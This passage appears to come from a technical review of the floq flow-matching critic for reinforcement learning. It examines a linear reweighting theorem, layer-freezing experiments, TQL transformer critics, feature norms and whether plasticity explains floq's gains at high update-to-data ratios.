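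Bordne and Biedenkapp also compared resets with layer normalisation. They trained soft actor-critic, a widely used online method, on three simulated walking and running tasks and added noise to the agent's observations or actions. Resets, layer normalisation or both improved final performance on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest one. Resets alone beat the combination at every noise level when observations were noisy, but the combination performed better when actions were noisy.

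In the most difficult noisy settings, the main cause of failure was what they call TD instability, in which the Q-values diverge, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. Marcel Hussing and colleagues had argued in 2024 that early divergence of this kind also explains primacy bias. This matters for floq because a critic that fails after its targets change may have lost the ability to learn, or its own estimates may have diverged.

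### Reweighting features in a linear model

Agrawalla and colleagues analyse a critic simple enough to solve by hand, to show how a flow could adapt without new features. Let $x$ be the list of numbers describing the state and action. A linear monolithic critic predicts $w^\top x$, where the weight vector $w$ is the product of several layers.

The flow version takes $T-1$ steps of size $h = 1/(T-1)$. Step $t$ has a feature vector $u_t$ and a gain $v_t$, which sets how strongly the velocity depends on the current estimate $z$. The velocity is $v_t z + u_t^\top x$, so the step changes the estimate to

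$$z \leftarrow (1 + h v_t)\,z + h\,u_t^\top x.$$

Each step adds something of its own and multiplies everything that earlier steps added by $1 + h v_t$. If the starting noise averages zero, the average prediction is

$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \beta_t\, u_t^\top x, \qquad \beta_t = h \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (1 + h v_k).$$

The effective weights are thus a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by a coefficient that depends on the gains of the later steps.

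For example, $T = 3$ gives two steps of size 0.5, with coefficients $\beta_1 = 0.5\,(1 + 0.5\,v_2)$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$. If the feature vectors are $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0, 1)$, the effective weights are (0.5, 0.5) when $v_2 = 0$ and (1, 0.5) when $v_2 = 2$. For the input (−60, −40), raising $v_2$ from 0 to 2 moves the prediction from −50 to −80 without changing either feature vector.

In general, the effective weights change during training at the rate

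$$\dot w = \sum_t \beta_t\, \dot u_t + \sum_t \dot\beta_t\, u_t,$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The first sum is feature learning and the second is reweighting. The theorem covers a stretch of training in which every $u_t$ stays fixed. The flow's predictions can still change through the second sum, whereas a monolithic critic has no second sum and can change its predictions only by changing its features. Agrawalla and colleagues extend the result to ensembles that average monolithic critics with fixed weights.

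### What the theorem leaves out

The comparison is uneven because it counts every weight of the monolithic critic as a feature. Fixing them all leaves the critic unable to change its predictions, while the flow can still adjust its gains. A monolithic network with one trainable layer could also adapt. Suppose its hidden layer computes $u_1^\top x$ and $u_2^\top x$, and its output layer multiplies them by $a_1$ and $a_2$. With the hidden layer fixed, training the output layer can move the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), as the flow can. It can also reach (1, 1), which the flow can't because $\beta_2$ is always 0.5. An ensemble with trainable mixing weights would have the same freedom.

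Agrawalla and colleagues stress that the difference comes from the supervision, not from what each model can represent. The flow-matching loss trains each gain directly, but it trains the features at the same time. The theorem proves that predictions can change through the gains alone, but it doesn't establish how much of the change happens that way in practice.

Reweighting can also only combine existing features. With eight steps, the model has seven adjustable coefficients, because the last one is fixed. The four-legged robot's state and action together contain 37 numbers. Reweighting can therefore move the effective weights in at most seven directions out of 37, and any other change requires new features.

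The loss in the paper's own model raises a further difficulty. If the target is exactly $w^{*\top} x$, the loss at time $\tau$ of the flow reaches zero when

$$v = -\frac{1}{1-\tau}, \qquad u = \frac{w^*}{1-\tau}.$$

The ideal velocity field has the same gain for every target, and only its features depend on the target. A model that fit a new target perfectly would therefore keep its old gains but have new features, which is the opposite of what reweighting requires.

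In the two-step example, the second step takes place at time 0.5 and has an ideal gain of −2. This makes $\beta_1$ zero, so the prediction depends only on the last step's features. To move the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), training has to change $u_2$ from (1, 1) to (2, 1).

Recovery and reweighting therefore conflict. Later steps correct errors by cancelling what earlier steps contributed, but reweighting works only if those contributions persist, and a gain of 2 would double an early error.

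A trained critic may fall somewhere in between. The rough estimate of $c = 0.7$ for the large HumanoidMaze corresponds to a gain of −1.4 in the second step, which leaves $\beta_1$ at 0.15. The gains also shift temporarily when the targets move. According to the paper's formula for how fast the gains change, they depend on the average size of the targets and rise above their ideal level when the targets grow. Some reweighting could happen then, before the features adjust.

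Finally, the linear model gives each step its own features and gain, while floq uses a single network for all steps. If every step in the linear model shared one feature vector, the gains could only scale the whole prediction up or down. That would help somewhat, because TD targets often grow in magnitude. In the maze example with 100 steps to the goal, they go from −1 to −63.4. But the targets for actions closer to the goal settle earlier and at different values, so the pattern of targets across actions changes too. Floq's network is nonlinear and takes the time as an input, so it can produce different features at different steps. However, an update that improves the features for one step can alter them for the others.

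### Freezing most of the network

The more persuasive evidence comes from trained critics. On four tasks, Agrawalla and colleagues trained floq and FQL offline for 500,000 steps. They then froze all but the last two layers of each critic and continued TD learning on the same data. If the early features are general enough, the last two layers should be able to use them to fit later targets.

FQL's success rate fell to nearly zero in almost all environments and hardly recovered. Floq kept improving after the freeze. It ended about level with its unfrozen version on three of the four tasks and stayed competitive on the fourth.

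This result goes beyond the theorem, because the monolithic critic kept some trainable layers. If these were the last hidden layer and the output layer, about a third of its weights could still change. It failed even though it could, in principle, have adapted by recombining its old features.

Agrawalla and colleagues repeated the test with other critics:

| Critic | After the freeze |
|---|---|
| FQL's plain network | collapsed |
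| Monolithic ResNet | collapsed |
| Monolithic transformer | collapsed |
| Floq trained only at time 0, with one step | better than FQL, less stable than full floq |
| Full floq | close to its unfrozen version |

The ResNet failed, so a chain of repeated additions is probably not enough by itself. The one-step critic's result suggests that predicting a velocity from random starting values already makes the features more reusable, and that training at all flow times and integrating over several steps makes them more so.

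Frozen layers in a monolithic critic always give the same output for a given state and action, but in floq their output also depends on the current estimate and the time. When a target moves from −60 to −80, the estimates on the way there change, and so do the frozen layers' outputs. The two trainable layers then act on those outputs at every integration step. Integration could absorb a change in the target this way, without needing the separate gains of the linear model.

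### What the freezing test measures

The test shows whether old features remain sufficient, but a network can also stay plastic by learning new ones. FQL doesn't collapse on these tasks when its layers aren't frozen, so it can evidently still change its features usefully. The test is better evidence that floq's features are reusable than that FQL's network has lost its ability to learn.

It is also odd that FQL's success rate fell far below the level it had reached before the freeze. If its last layers merely couldn't fit the new targets, we might expect the rate to stop rising or to slip a little. One possible reason for the collapse is TD instability. A critic with restricted features makes larger errors, these enter its next targets, and the values may drift further with each round. Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked the largest Q-values during training to separate such divergence from plasticity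 loss. Agrawalla and colleagues report only success rates for the freezing test, so either divergence or plasticity loss could be responsible.

A simpler difference may also explain part of the advantage that full floq and its one-step version had over FQL. FQL's policy learns directly from the frozen network, while floq's policy learns from a distilled critic. Agrawalla and colleagues don't specify whether they froze the distilled critic too. If they didn't, floq had an additional network that could still adapt in full. This wouldn't explain why the one-step version did worse than full floq, since both presumably used distillation.

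A more direct measure of plasticity exists. Bordne and Biedenkapp, adapting a method by Lyle and colleagues, take a network partway through training and ask it to fit small random changes to its own predictions. For each input, the new target is the current prediction plus $\sin\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random angle. They train the network on this task for a fixed number of steps and compute the share of the error that it removes:

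$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

The squared error starts at about 0.5, the average of $\sin^2\varepsilon$. If training reduces it to 0.1, the network's plasticity is 0.8. The starting error is always about the same, so scores from early and late in training are comparable. A version of this test for floq and FQL would show whether FQL loses plasticity on OGBench and whether floq retains it. The March paper contains no such measurement.

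### The transformer baseline and TQL

The transformer critic in the freezing test represents the state and action together as four tokens, the units that a transformer processes. It was strong before the freeze and usually performed slightly better than a ResNet critic, so a poor architecture doesn't explain its collapse.

Agrawalla and colleagues had first tried TQL because they expected it to preserve plasticity better. In a transformer, each token's attention weights determine how much information it takes from each of the others. Dong and colleagues found that in large transformer critics, nearly all the weight ends up on a few tokens. On the two-block Cube tasks, average success fell from 46% with the smallest network to 6% with the largest. TQL uses entropy to measure how evenly attention is spread, and steers each layer's entropy towards a chosen level. With this change, success rose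 by 43% from the smallest network to the largest.

The two teams got very different results with TQL:

| Tasks | TQL | Comparison critic |
|---|---|---|
| 25 manipulation tasks, from Dong and colleagues | 40% | floq, 34% |
| AntSoccer, from Agrawalla and colleagues | 15% | their own transformer, 40% |
| HumanoidMaze, large, from Agrawalla and colleagues | 0% | their own transformer, 45% |

TQL's lead over floq on the manipulation tasks comes almost entirely from the two-block Cube tasks, where TQL scored 67% and floq 41%. In the other four environments, the two were within three points. Agrawalla and colleagues ran the official TQL code on walking tasks that Dong and colleagues hadn't tuned it for. A score of 0% may mean that the target entropy was wrong for that robot.

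TQL is a monolithic critic with no integration steps or velocity supervision, yet it beats floq on one group of tasks by preventing one particular kind of collapse. At least some of the weaknesses of monolithic critics can therefore be fixed without flow matching. The transformer that failed the freezing test had no entropy control, so it would be useful to know whether TQL's features survive the same test.

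### Feature norms under three kinds of target

Agrawalla and colleagues also compared the features themselves, measuring the norm, or length, of the feature vector in the last two hidden layers throughout training. Earlier work had linked growing norms to instability and treated small ones as desirable.

In the last hidden layer, the norm followed the size of the Q-values in both critics. In the layer before it, floq's norm fell quickly, while FQL's fell more slowly according to the paper's figure caption but rose according to its summary. Agrawalla and colleagues infer that floq's last layer and the integration set the size of the Q-values, so earlier layers don't have to change whenever the targets grow.

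They then trained floq with SARSA and Monte Carlo targets. In both cases its feature norms looked much like the monolithic critic's, and the rapid fall appeared only under TD learning.

The three versions use different targets but share the same network, noise interval, dense velocity supervision and training data. If flow matching produced small norms by itself, they should appear with every kind of target. Only the TD targets keep moving throughout training, so the most natural explanation is that floq's features differ when the critic has to follow moving targets.

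TD learning and SARSA also differ in the next actions they use. Under TD learning, the policy can propose actions that don't appear in the dataset, so the critic has to extrapolate. SARSA uses only recorded actions. Extrapolation might therefore cause the change in feature norms even if the targets eventually settled. Researchers could separate the effects of extrapolation and moving targets by training floq on TD targets from a frozen policy, which Groom and colleagues used to test the accuracy of distributional critics. A frozen policy still proposes new actions, but the targets stop moving once the critic has converged.

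It is also unclear how much can be learned from a feature norm. Agrawalla and colleagues measured the features after layer normalisation, which gives every vector of 512 features the same length, about 22.6, and then applies learned scale factors and offsets. A falling norm therefore mostly means that the scale factors and offsets have shrunk. The next layer can compensate with larger weights, so the features may still carry the same information at a smaller scale.

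The norm also doesn't show how many directions the features use or how many units are dead. Agrawalla and colleagues mention both problems, and in their introduction they credit floq with more "isotropic" features, meaning ones spread more evenly over all directions. But they report only norms. Large norms, features that use few directions, and dead units don't always occur together, so small norms are weak evidence that floq avoids the other two problems.

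### Does plasticity cause the gain at high UTD ratios?

In their conference slides, Agrawalla and colleagues present the high-UTD results under the heading "Consequences of Plastic Feature Learning". The March paper makes a similar argument that if floq's features can fit moving targets, floq should benefit more from heavy data reuse, which it does.

The result fits the prediction, but other explanations fit it too. Floq might compute more accurate values, which would make its targets steadier and so put less strain on the features. Healthy features would then be partly a result of better learning rather than its cause. Floq's lead was also about as large offline, without heavy data reuse, so the high-UTD experiment doesn't isolate a problem that only plasticity could solve.

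Agrawalla and colleagues froze layers and recorded feature norms in offline training, but they don't report either measurement for the high-UTD runs. It is therefore unknown whether FQL's features deteriorated in those runs, or whether they deteriorated most on the tasks where floq's lead was largest.

Some evidence favours a role for plasticity. FQL's training became less stable at the highest ratios, and Agrawalla and colleagues saw no significant overestimation, which removes one common alternative explanation. The freezing results also show a large difference in how well old features support new targets. Plasticity is a plausible contributor to the gain, but so far these experiments show only that the gain occurs alongside more reusable features.

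Resets would provide a stronger test because they restore a network's ability to learn without adding integration steps or velocity supervision. Researchers already use them in this setting. If lost plasticity is what limits FQL, regular resets should help it much more than floq and close much of the gap between them. The network could relearn with little new experience after each reset, because the old dataset stays in the buffer and a high UTD ratio allows many updates per environment step.
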